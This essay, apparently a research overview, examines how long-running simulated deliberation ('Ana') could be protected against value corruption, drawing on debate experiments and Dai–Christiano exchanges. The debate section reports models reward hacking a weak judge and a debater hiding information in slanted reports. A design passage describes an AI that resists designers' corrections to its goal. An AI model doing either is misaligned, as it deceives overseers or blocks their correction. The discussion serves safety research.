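Comparing several runs avoids having to decide which version of Ana is in charge. Suppose that five copies deliberate separately, that each has an independent 20% chance of becoming corrupted, and that the designers adopt the majority's conclusion. If corrupted copies all reach the same wrong conclusion, the chance that at least three are corrupted is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

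Now add a 10% chance of a common cause that corrupts every copy, such as a misleading book in the library they all use. The chance of a corrupted majority becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 5.8% ≈ 15%.

More runs reduce the independent errors but not the common cause.

| Number of runs | Independent errors only | With a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 6% | 15% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 10% |

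Unanimous agreement can therefore be less reassuring than a four-to-one split. In this example, if all five copies agree, there is about a 25% chance that they are all corrupted. If four agree and one dissents, the chance that the four are wrong is only about 1.5%, because the dissent rules out the common cause. A real common cause might miss one of the copies, so a designer shouldn't rely on these exact figures, but should still consider whether unanimous copies of the same person have all been corrupted by the same thing.

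He can make a common cause less likely by using different people, libraries and opening questions, but the results are then harder to interpret. If Ana and a cattle farmer disagree after a thousand years, one of them may be corrupted, or both may have reasoned well from different values.

The runs also stop being independent once the deliberators talk to one another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of language-model judges that had to decide which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. The judges first read a debate between two AI systems, one defending each statement. The researchers had told some judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one.

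When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often (27.8%) than correct ones (11.1%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the rules tested.

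The mixed panels were already more accurate before the debates, and the researchers planted the judges' mistaken beliefs, so the percentages don't apply to people. But the results suggest that Ana's copies should write down their conclusions before they talk, and that five different deliberators would be more useful than fifty copies of one.

Designers could also repeatedly divide the deliberators into groups and continue only with the most successful ones. In the comments on Christiano's post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai asked whether human reasoning had come this far only because of competition between societies. He thought Enlightenment habits of thought had spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up. He feared that without such pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions, since people also use them to show which group they belong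 to. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check. He guessed that it might prevent about half the losses from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, but few of the losses from harder mistakes.

A designer who imitates this has to choose what counts as success. Competing societies need accurate beliefs about crops and armies, so competition selects against errors about those. But a group that has stopped caring about animals can forecast harvests as well as one that hasn't. If the designer instead keeps the groups whose moral conclusions impress him most, he is searching for convincing arguments, which has the dangers described earlier.

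### Letting the runs trade

Neyman's memo on traps includes an idea from the philosopher Will MacAskill that doesn't require anyone to identify the corrupted runs. Designers would try a hundred ways of reflecting and use the result of each to decide what happens in a different part of the universe. Ten might end with good values and ninety in traps. Without trade, those good values would be followed in only a tenth of the universe, but gains from trade might be large enough that the good values end up 90% satisfied across all of it.

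For example, one run might want no animal to suffer anywhere, while another has lost all concern for animals and wants as much meat as possible. If growing meat without animals costs 2% more, the first run can pay the difference, and both get nearly everything they want. Trade works well here because the second run is indifferent to suffering, but it would work much less well if that run wanted animals to suffer. A run might also threaten to cause suffering it doesn't care about, just so that others will pay it not to.

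Runs that trade with each other have to communicate, which is dangerous if some of them hold viral values. Ninety corrupted runs could convert ten sound ones while negotiating with them. The runs could limit this risk by exchanging only short offers through AI negotiators, but they would then miss more complicated deals. The designers also have to accept that runs with values they would consider terrible will control most of the universe's resources from the start.

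### Looking for bad reasons inside a mind

A fresh copy of Ana can't safely read an argument that might be a trap, but she could watch what it does to another copy. Neyman proposed a more precise version of this idea, based on research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he works. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces that research with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. ARC wants to distinguish cases where the AI expects the diamond to stay in place from cases where it expects someone to tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to be there. The AI may predict the same pictures in both cases, but its internal workings may differ.

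The same approach might reveal why a simulated person came to believe something. An AI would simulate Ana considering a new argument and check whether she had followed reasoning that seemed sound to her or the argument had exploited some quirk of her brain. It would flag arguments that exploited a quirk, and the Ana who was actually deliberating would never see them.

One commenter thought this was unlikely to work, because there are too many possible values for anyone to specify in advance which mental steps can justify one. Even a list of very general steps would need to be so broad that designers would again have to choose between exploring new values and avoiding traps. Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate good reasons from bad ones, but thought it might be possible to measure whether a person could still be talked out of a value. This second test would catch many traps,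 but it would also flag Ana's belief that cruelty is wrong, which nobody could easily talk her out of. Being flagged is therefore a better reason to delay a conclusion than to reject it.

Another difficulty is that the AI needs examples of the usual ways of becoming convinced to recognise an anomalous one, and people usually become convinced partly through flattery, tiredness and the wish to agree with their friends. The screen might accept all of these but flag a real moral discovery because nobody had ever reasoned that way before. It would also probably pass Carlsmith's egoist novel, whose readers follow its reasoning and find it sound. The designers can test their method on the diamond because there is a fact about where it is, but philosophers disagree about whether there are any such facts about values.

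### Proving something about an idea without revealing it

MacAskill also suggested using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. If the balls differ in colour, she can always say whether he swapped them; otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Bob is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

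Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a good value system must have some property P, and Alice says she has found one that has it. Bob fears she is infected with a viral idea and wants to spread it. With a zero-knowledge proof, she could show him that her value system has P without exposing him to its details.

This could make Ana's search much safer. In the earlier example, 1% of the value systems she met were good and 3% were traps. If every good system has property P and only a tenth of the traps do, asking for P raises her chance of meeting a good one first from 25% to about 77%. But this assumes that nobody is designing traps for her. Someone who knows which property she asks for can build a trap that has it and give her a valid proof that it does.

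To use such a proof, Alice and Bob would also have to state both the value system and the property in exact mathematical terms. Nobody can yet define "conscious" precisely enough to do this for a requirement never to torture a conscious being. MacAskill's suggestion also covers zero-knowledge arguments, which usually need fewer resources but protect Bob only if Alice has limited computing power. They would give no protection in Christiano's 2012 design, where the modelled person has an unlimited computer. If Ana wants to understand a value system before she adopts it, she still has to look at it.

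### Debate in front of a judge

A designer could have another AI argue against a dangerous argument in front of Ana instead of hiding it from her. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

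The panel experiments above come from a larger study of this method by Carro and colleagues, which also included 507 decisions by human judges. The researchers chose little-known subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure about half the judges began with a false general belief. Among people judging alone, 41% picked the true statement before reading a debate and 58% did afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judges could question it, their accuracy didn't improve. Combining the votes of separate judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

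Debate helped the human judges, but about four in ten of them still chose the false statement. Among AI judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards. If Ana had already drifted, a debate might likewise make her more certain of her new view.

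*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. There, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

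Another problem is that debaters trained to win can learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge model accepted its solution. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers for training.

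But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. A critic of Ana's moral conclusions would have the same incentive to fool its judge, and a 150-word limit would leave it little space to argue about the moral standing of crabs.

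Even a debate that produces the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many accurate ways to win and can choose among them for its own purposes. In their mathematical model, one side reports a probability at each step of a long calculation. The other side can challenge a report, but the judge tolerates small errors. The first side can therefore shift every report slightly to convey information about an unrelated question and still win. Halving the shift cuts the information conveyed at each step to about a quarter, but the total grows with the number of steps.

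This resembles the patient manipulator who always picks the most useful of several natural replies, and the remedy is similar. Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for errors that persist in one direction over many steps, which leaves less room for slanted answers but gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information the judge receives, so it doesn't show how far a real person's values would move.

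### Debates with no answer key

These experiments used factual, programming or mathematical questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether debate had helped. Kenton and colleagues list difficult value judgements among the tasks that need a method like debate, but they trained and tested their model only on mathematics. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to questions whose answers no program can check.

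Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on 145 moral and other subjective questions. Four language models argued both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The questions had no correct answers, so the study could only measure what influenced the verdicts, not whether the judge became more accurate.

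The judge's leanings seem to have mattered a great deal. On any given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. When the researchers let the models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, the models often switched to the judge's side. When the models spoke in turn, the second speaker had a clear advantage.

The models were also more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. The study treats the first result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. That result is less reassuring for Ana, because a model can sincerely hold a mistaken moral view. If both debaters come from the same company and share a moral leaning, the side they believe in has an advantage whether or not it is right.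 Ana will not see this, because the debaters argue opposite sides in front of her.

Debate could still help her with the parts of a moral argument that she can check. A critic could point out the inconsistent uses of "suffering" that no copy reading only 300 pages would notice, and she could confirm the inconsistency by looking up both pages. But if the critic said that the argument gives too little weight to crabs, she couldn't check that by looking up a page.

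## Would a sheltered environment protect the deliberators?

Critics, vetoes and votes deal with a bad influence after it has reached Ana. A designer could instead try to limit the bad influences in her surroundings. Her simulated house already keeps out strangers, but it also keeps out animals, and their absence alone wore away her concern for them. A good shelter has to preserve whatever sustained her values, and the designer may not know what that is.

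### An ordinary town

In 2018 Wei Dai suggested a fuller kind of shelter. The deliberators would be emulations, detailed computer models of people's whole brains, living with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Ana might live in a copy of her own town, with her friends and her veterinary practice. Nobody outside could send her manipulative messages, and she would have new experiences only when she was ready for them.

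Dai calls such people "idealized humans", but only their circumstances are improved. One commenter pointed out that they would have the same weaknesses as anyone else if they left the sheltered environment, and that an inaccurate emulation might make worse decisions than the original person.

The town does spare Ana the difficult task of building a world from nothing, which Christiano's 2012 design leaves to the modelled person. A critic in *Formalizing value extrapolation* thought that this task could change someone's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug, and that small early choices about the environment could have large effects later. In Dai's version someone else builds the world, which gives that person a designer's usual opportunities to steer the deliberators.

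Ordinary surroundings should also keep Ana's gut reactions working, and another commenter trusted such reactions more than reflection. If someone's grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the feeling that this must be wrong may be the only thing that stops them.

Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but gave a case where instinct is little help. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down after saving it? What if the player never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Refusing to shut anything down is also risky, because it could waste resources that would do far more good elsewhere. Even if a shelter gives Ana ordinary neighbours and patients, many of the questions she has to answer will be as strange as this one.

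### Acting before the answer is ready

An AI would need enormous computing power to simulate a town of people for centuries, and it has to act in the meantime. Dai therefore proposed a hybrid approach. The AI's final goal refers to what the sheltered people would eventually conclude, but the designers give the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real people.

Suppose the AI asks the real Ana whether to close a fish farm, and she says yes. It takes this as evidence that the sheltered Ana would say the same. Ten years later, an advertising campaign has convinced nearly everyone, including Ana, that fish feel nothing. An AI that simply did what people wanted would now keep the farm open. Dai's kind of AI can consider whether someone who had never seen the campaign would agree, and give the real Ana's opinion less weight. Once it is powerful enough, it can work out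 the sheltered people's conclusion without relying on real people.

A commenter suggested making these predictions with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished. The designers would start a slow simulation of the sheltered people and give the inductor everything the simulated people had said so far, along with statements from real people. Even if the simulation had reached only its second month, the inductor could use these statements to estimate what the sheltered people would say in year 50. The commenter also suggested that a tree of consulting copies, as in HCH, could make the predictions instead. The copies would ask how a real person's circumstances differ from those in the shelter, and whether anything had compromised what that person said.

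Participants in the 2012 thread had noticed that an AI whose goal depends on an unfinished calculation has no moral guidance until it learns the result, and could do terrible damage in the meantime. The hint addresses this problem because Dai's AI can at least start with what living people want.

But living people lose the final say. Dai wanted the AI to begin estimating the sheltered people's views as soon as it could, without waiting for real people to contradict one another, because real people might all be corrupted in the same direction. Dai also wanted the AI to protect itself from real people and resist attempts to change its final goal. If the designers later find a mistake in their description of the shelter and try to correct it, the AI will resist them.

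The AI may also mistake progress for corruption, especially early on, when its predictions are poor. If the real Ana reads new research and starts to care about crabs, the AI has to guess whether the sheltered Ana, who hasn't read the research, would have changed her mind too.

### Judging from a safe distance

Rohin Shah said that in many situations he would trust the people living through them more than idealized people judging from somewhere safe. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, was an acceptable way to interrogate people. Hitchens accepted an offer to be waterboarded to test that view, and quickly changed his mind. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, since otherwise it would be useless for interrogation, but going through it taught him something that descriptions had not. Shah added that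 real life would be unfamiliar to people in a shelter, which is a reason to distrust their judgement of it.

Christiano replied that the sheltered person can choose any experience that seems likely to improve their views, and has more options than people limited by technology or competition. Dai agreed. Real people often have to deal with strange new situations before they are ready, whereas sheltered people can first work out how to do so safely. Shah had thought the shelter was meant to keep such experiences away altogether, and withdrew his objection when he learned that it was meant to let people choose when to have them.

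He also mentioned that, even with this freedom, a sheltered person might choose not to be waterboarded, although the experience matters for deciding what should happen to people outside. Ana could spend a month working in a simulated slaughterhouse, but in a pleasant town she can always put it off for another year. If the month is compulsory, the designer is again deciding what will influence her.

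### When the deliberators know where they are

Christiano accepted that the idealization itself causes some problems, however comfortable the environment. One, which he credited to Vladimir Slepnev, is that the person may conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result.

This could undo the benefit of a familiar town. If Ana decides that the dogs in her waiting room are only pictures, treating them may no longer remind her why she cares about dogs. The designer could simulate the dogs in enough detail that they feel pain, but then he would be creating suffering to keep her values steady. He could also hide the truth from her. But she can't give a considered answer about what a powerful AI should do unless she knows what the answer is for, and he would have to deceive her for centuries.

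Christiano credited Dai with raising a second problem, that sheltered people may look after themselves instead of the people they are supposed to represent. The same objection appears in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. If egoism is the right morality, or people's true values are partly selfish, the simulated people would eventually realise this and get the AI to value them instead of the biological people outside. According to the comment, this is a difficulty for indirect normativity in general, including CEV.

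Part of the difficulty is that "I" refers to a different person for each Ana. If the real Ana says "I want a long and happy life", she means the woman whose brain the designers scanned, but a sheltered Ana who reaches the same conclusion means herself. She hasn't reasoned badly, so more careful thought won't correct her. Predicting her instead of running her doesn't help either, because the AI will predict the same selfish answer and might then build her town to carry it out.

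Another comment in the thread described the arrangement as a trade. The AI cares only about the number that the simulated people choose, and they care about our world but can't affect it directly, so the AI makes our world good in exchange for a high score. The trade benefits us only as long as the simulated people still care about our world. After several centuries in a comfortable town, among people they love, they might want something else in exchange for the score.

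### Living people who take their time

Living people who deliberate for themselves avoid this confusion about whom to serve. In his 2021 post on decoupling deliberation from competition, Christiano asked how they could deliberate while AI was changing everything around them. By deliberation he meant working out what we want, learning about the world and from one another, and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It spreads whatever ideas and habits help people win, and Christiano feared that AI would speed this up until our values had changed in ways we didn't want.

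If two rivals, Alice and Bob, agreed to stop competing until they had finished thinking, they would have to give up any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano thought this was a lot to ask. He suggested that they instead delegate the competition to AI systems that reliably serve them. The systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep Alice and Bob safe. Alice and Bob could think at their own pace, then tell the systems how to use whatever the systems had gained.

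In an earlier exchange with Dai, Christiano had described an extreme form of this. A person stays in a box, or perhaps in cold storage, reflects and grows on their own schedule, and takes control of their resources only when they are mature enough. The 2021 picture is closer to ordinary life, with many people talking, raising children and making small changes to themselves. Even if technology could make someone far more intelligent overnight, Christiano thought people should go slowly, because the moral changes we know and trust have come from communities that adjusted their norms over generations.

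Dai had doubted that anyone could guard such a group. Christiano argued that guarding people in a secure box for a hundred years should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the guards could simply block all messages to the people inside. Dai answered that an AI can defend itself by making copies, checking them against one another and spreading across space, which people in a box can't do. Dai added that an attacker might find a loophole in the AI's definition of security and get a message inside. Dai also asked how many of the people would vote to go back in for another century if they hadn't worked out how to use their power safely during the first.

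Christiano replied that once emulation was possible, most of the AI's defences would work for people too. He didn't think the AI needed a precise definition of security, as long as it understood what it means to give the people inside control of resources. The box could also grow into something like a small city and then a small country, where many people would be happy to stay. But anyone who leaves early takes control of immense resources before they are ready, so the plan relies on people being content to wait.

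Competition can also enter the deliberation itself. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each can mislead the other. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then neither would know whether the other had become hostile. Christiano suggested that they might share details of their histories, or join new communities whose origins both could trust. He expected this part to be messy and didn't think people could completely separate deliberation from competition.

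Deliberators also have less reason to compromise once they know who is winning. While Alice and Bob are equally unsure who will end up stronger, both have reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they deliberate slowly and the winner becomes obvious before they finish, that reason disappears. They could agree early on to avoid learning the result. Alternatively, the winner could simulate a world in which the other had won. If Alice wins, and Bob would have simulated her victory had he won, she can't be sure whether she really won or is in his simulation, so she has a reason to be generous.

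### What people would say, or what they do say

Christiano later made a similar change to how he defined the AI's goal. His 2012 formula used what a modelled person would conclude in a hypothetical world, but he came to prefer using what people actually conclude in the real one, which he expected to be safer and easier to implement. He also wanted to avoid definitions based on what people would have said if they had stayed safe, because he thought these would reintroduce many of the old problems.

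The change puts the AI in the same world as the people who will judge it. If it cared only about their final verdict, it would have every reason to interfere with their thinking. Christiano therefore added a check on each short period, such as an hour. It asks people to look at who they actually became and estimate how much value was lost by replacing themselves with that person. If L₁ is the share lost in the first hour, L₂ the share lost in the second and so on, and S is the final verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, his proposal amounts to

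U = S × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ).

The AI tries to make U high. U is the product of the hourly scores, so an hour in which all the value is lost reduces it to zero. If U were their sum, the AI might kill Ana, replace her with an obedient robot and make up for one terrible hour with many good ones.

Slow changes are harder to handle. In the example where Ana gives animals 1% less weight each year, the loss is only about one part in a million per hour, even if animals are all she cares about. After a thousand years, she would have less than 0.01% of her original concern for animals. The formula would record almost all of this loss if someone measured it correctly, but it records nothing if she reports no loss each hour.

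A commenter asked Christiano about this kind of tampering, where small hidden changes build up until people are easy to please. He replied that any tampering large enough to corrupt the final judgement should receive an hourly score near zero. But the scorer would have to understand everything relevant that the AI understood, which he regarded as the core of the safety problem. He also expected many problems with his way of combining the scores.

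Another commenter defended the hypothetical version, arguing that an AI that can't influence the process defining its goal may behave badly at first but will correct itself once it predicts the process more accurately. If the AI spoils a real deliberation, there may be no unspoiled version to consult.

The same commenter suggested using real deliberation to prepare for a hypothetical one. An AI that could protect people without changing their values would give them time to learn how to build faithful imitations of human minds, which could then take over the long reflection. Christiano agreed that real deliberators would probably become emulations eventually, for the speed and other advantages. They would then face Slepnev's and Dai's problems again, but they would have chosen to become emulations and had time to prepare.

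### Reasoning without rivals

Dai's doubts about how well people reason without competition were an objection to decoupling, and Christiano had already described some of the danger in his 2021 post. If people's resources don't depend on how well they deliberate, a community with terrible habits of argument keeps its share of the future, and so does someone who never thinks about what to do with their share. A careless person who would normally lose influence gradually keeps it long enough to build a dangerous AI or drive themselves insane.

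Dai thought standards of reasoning were already slipping. Several people close to him had become certain that someone had stolen a US presidential election, and he couldn't talk them out of it. In local policy discussions, he saw people weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. He also thought cable news and social media had damaged habits of reasoning without anyone intending it.

Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would become permanent and widespread. He noted that many scenarios with a lot of backsliding depend on violence and insecure property, which a good shelter would remove. Dai accepted that direct evidence about permanence is hard to find. Dai's examples also come from societies full of competition, so they suggest that competition is a weak safeguard, not that reasoning would get worse without it.

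His argument about motives was better. People think and speak largely to show that they are clever, loyal or successful, which brings them jobs, allies and partners. Nobody knows what would happen to this motive if AI systems did all the competing, or what would happen to discussion without it. A colleague who wants to look clever may be the only person in Ana's town who bothers to find the flaw in her argument. The same desire could also make the colleague defend his own mistakes for decades, so removing it might help as well as harm.

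Christiano hoped to keep some of the discipline. States could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. Society could restrict people until they had shown a reasonably high level of competence. Careful deliberators could look for choices that would have made them lose in open competition, then consider whether they still endorsed those choices. The designer of Ana's town could likewise build several towns and let people move between them. But a town whose residents had forgotten about animals might be just as pleasant to live in, so people would have no reason to leave.

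### Criticism, information and time

A stricter shelter lets less criticism reach the people inside. Dai doubted that he could ever work out his values without talking to others. Discussing AI systems that screen messages, he considered one that blocks anything an uncorrupted friend would be unlikely to say. If the friend honestly changed his mind in an unexpected direction, his own AI might warn him that saying so could get him blocked. Moral progress would then depend on which views the filters rated as likely. A filter based on the opinions Ana's friends held on the first day might block the one friend who had since learned that crabs feel pain.

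Sheltered deliberation also takes time. Christiano estimated that each year of delay would lose roughly a billionth of the future's value. A thousand years of reflection would then lose about a millionth, which is a very small loss if everyone waits. If some people don't, they could claim distant resources or build destructive technology while the others are still thinking. Emulations could avoid much of this problem by running quickly. Christiano had imagined ordinary biological people getting ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but he admitted even this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that people would make agreements at high speed beforehand, so those who deliberated slowly would not lose too much.

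*Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) maps the groups with a stake in reaching "viatopia" and looks for practical routes to it. Viatopia is an intermediate state of society that would help humanity converge on the best futures. This work bears on the problem of time, because society can reflect slowly only if powerful groups support doing so or at least agree not to race ahead.

Another proposal asks anyone who lets AI systems improve themselves to preserve the option of living in a world without such AI. People there could criticise one another freely without AI systems trying to persuade them. But their world would exist alongside far more powerful AI systems, so they would depend on others for protection, and they might know little about conditions outside.

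Dai has more recently proposed getting outside criticism from simulated societies. An AI would simulate thousands of civilisations and store their philosophical conclusions in a secure database. Nobody would read the arguments at first, because some might be dangerous. Simple programs would count how many civilisations thought they had solved a problem and how many different solutions they had found, and record which kinds of civilisation favoured which answer. People could use these results to decide which ideas were safest and most promising to look at.

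Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, asked why anyone who trusted an AI to pick out good reasoning wouldn't also trust it to do the reasoning. Dai answered that reasoning alone wouldn't produce these statistics. He also thought he might be too biased or corrupted to serve as the starting point for an idealized version of himself, so he wanted evidence from other minds.

If 700 out of 1,000 civilisations concluded that crabs don't matter, the conclusion might be true, or it might merely spread easily. The method also raises a moral problem. A participant in the 2012 thread objected that no moral person would want to simulate whole worlds like Earth, because some would contain terrible suffering. Simulating only pleasant civilisations would avoid this, but the database would then contain only the conclusions of sheltered people.

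## How serious is the danger, and is a theory of good philosophical reasoning needed?

Simulating thousands of civilisations to check one person's conclusions would take enormous effort. Whether precautions like this are worth taking depends on how likely people's values are to go wrong without them. In 2018 Wei Dai and Paul Christiano compared their guesses at that likelihood.

Dai worried that AI trying to help people could corrupt their values and so permanently destroy most of the future's potential value. He put this risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years (presumably years as people experience them, not calendar years). He thought the risk from badly motivated AI was about as large. Christiano guessed that work on how society's values change was about a tenth as cost-effective as work on AI's motives.

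Both were talking about the corruption of human values in general. Neither was estimating how often a specified deliberation process would fail.

The exchange also includes a 2% figure, which was Dai's reading of Christiano's view and which Christiano didn't accept. Dai asked how Christiano could expect only a 2% loss from drift and corruption, apparently having divided the 20% by ten. Christiano replied that his factor of ten was about the cost-effectiveness of the work, not the total value at risk.

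Dai and Christiano were closer on what to do. Dai knew of about 20 people working full time on AI motivation and nobody working on corruption, and argued that even a risk ten times smaller deserved at least two people. Christiano thought that ratio was roughly right.

### Christiano's case for worry

Dai hadn't set out an argument for a figure as high as 20%, so Christiano wrote one version of the case himself, without endorsing all of it:

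1. The values people act on may be very sensitive to changes in their surroundings.
2. Those values could change fast enough for a single generation to halve the value of the future.
3. AI may speed up the causes of drift far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent it. Christiano gave this perhaps 50%.
4. How well people prevent drift may depend heavily on how well they understand it.
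5. Several generations' worth of change may happen before anyone improves much on what people knew when AI arrived.
6. What people know now may be poor, and research might make it much better.

If three generations each halved the value of the future, only an eighth would be left. But Christiano pointed out that the argument needs all six of its steps to be true. If each step had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 12%.

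Steps 1 to 3 are about the danger, while steps 4 to 6 are mostly about whether research done now would reduce it. Suppose we keep Christiano's 50% for step 3 and give every other step 70%. The chance of serious drift is then about 25%, but the chance that research done now makes a difference is about 8%. Someone could therefore agree with Dai about the danger and still agree with Christiano that other work is more useful.

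Christiano's main doubts were about steps 4 and 6. He thought that people who care about drift and control their surroundings already have a fairly good way to avoid it, if someone has solved the problem of AI motivation. They can keep their thinking separate from competition, as in his plan for people to reflect in a secure box. He didn't think the problems Dai had raised with the box were likely enough to change the calculation. Outside such controlled situations, he thought the main obstacle was that most people don't care whether their values drift, so better understanding wouldn't help them.

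Dai drew the opposite conclusion from people's indifference, arguing that if users don't protect their values, AI designers will have more influence over them, so it matters more that the designers know how to use that influence well. If users care a little, Dai argued, protection that takes little effort could make a large difference. Dai also thought it would be easier to persuade a few designers than all their users. Christiano agreed that both kinds of work were reasonable, but warned that trying to influence how other people's values change is partly a contest over who gets the influence.

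Another participant distinguished people who live in a world managed by AI from people who control the AI, such as Hugh in HCH. It may be good for the first group's values to change, but if the controllers' values change, nothing is left to check the change against. "Values" here meant a person's idealized values, so Ana's discovery about crabs would count as learning what she had valued all along. The fading of her concern for dogs would be a real change, and there would be nothing to check it against because she is one of the controllers.

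Christiano's optimism about controlled situations applies better to Ana than to society at large, because her designers care about drift and choose her surroundings. However, her thousand years span about forty generations. If each generation lost only 2% of the remaining value, about 45% of the original would be left at the end. Her house would have to preserve her values much better than an ordinary society does.

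### What would a guarantee require?

The year before, Dai had answered the inductive argument for short-lived copies with a more basic objection, that a rigorous case for safety would need a theory of metaphilosophy. A system's designers can't show that it will handle philosophical arguments correctly unless they know what counts as handling them correctly.

An engineer can prove that a calculator adds correctly because arithmetic determines the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. Nothing comparable determines how far Ana should change her mind when she hears a clever argument that crabs don't matter. The designers can test her on arguments they know, but not on the ones she will invent in year 600. Dai found the need for a theory intuitively obvious, though he didn't completely rule out some counterintuitive way around it.

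When asked what kind of AI design could use such a theory, Dai could think of only two forms the knowledge might take. One was a set of instructions that people, or models of people, could follow to process philosophical arguments safely, along with reasons to believe the instructions work. Under one such instruction, for instance, Ana might have to wait a year before accepting any argument for caring less about something. But ordinary language is vague, and Ana would have to decide what counts as caring less. Dai also thought people have so many unknown weaknesses that it was hard to see how instructions could make them safe, or how anyone could be confident that the instructions had worked.

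The other form was a set of algorithms for reasoning about philosophy in a formal language, with a method for translating ordinary problems and arguments into it. Dai thought this was very far from anything people knew and didn't fit the direction of AI design at the time. As with zero-knowledge proofs, someone would have to define words like "suffering" exactly before Ana could use the method.

Dai was therefore not very optimistic about metaphilosophy either. He thought success might need an insight whose form he couldn't foresee, or a long period without an arms race. If he is right, nobody can currently give Ana's designers a guarantee. But a process without a guarantee may still work, and his argument includes no estimate of how often it would.

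In the 2018 exchange, Dai described how a theory might help. Suppose Ana tells her AI she wants to discover her true values by spending fifty years alone. If there are true values to discover, an AI that understood metaphilosophy could predict whether this was a reliable way to find them, and warn her if it wasn't. Christiano replied that an AI should warn her even if there is no moral truth, because helping someone get what they want includes pointing out anything that would completely change their mind. The AI would still need to know what fifty years of solitude does to a person's reasoning. Christiano thought that if AI turned out to be much worse at philosophy than at other work, debate and splitting questions into small parts were reasonable ways to improve its philosophical reasoning.

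### Do people need the theory?

Five years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wondered why almost nobody else was working on the problem. The post describes the views of four people without naming them. One expects the first very advanced AI, if it is aligned, to quickly create emulations of people and leave the philosophical questions to them. Another has an unpublished idea that they are fairly sure will work but is too busy to discuss it. A third keeps the problem in the back of their mind, and the fourth thinks it is important but is better suited to other work. Dai was not reassured. Relying on emulations would leave the problem to people in Ana's position, who could go wrong in all the ways she could.

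One commenter doubted that there was anything to solve, because there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The commenter also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence, and the commenter argued that someone who wants to understand people should similarly build institutions and learn from what goes wrong. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had cleared up this way. The commenter replied that building a company, raising money and debating people had clarified their own values more than reading or thinking could have in the same time.

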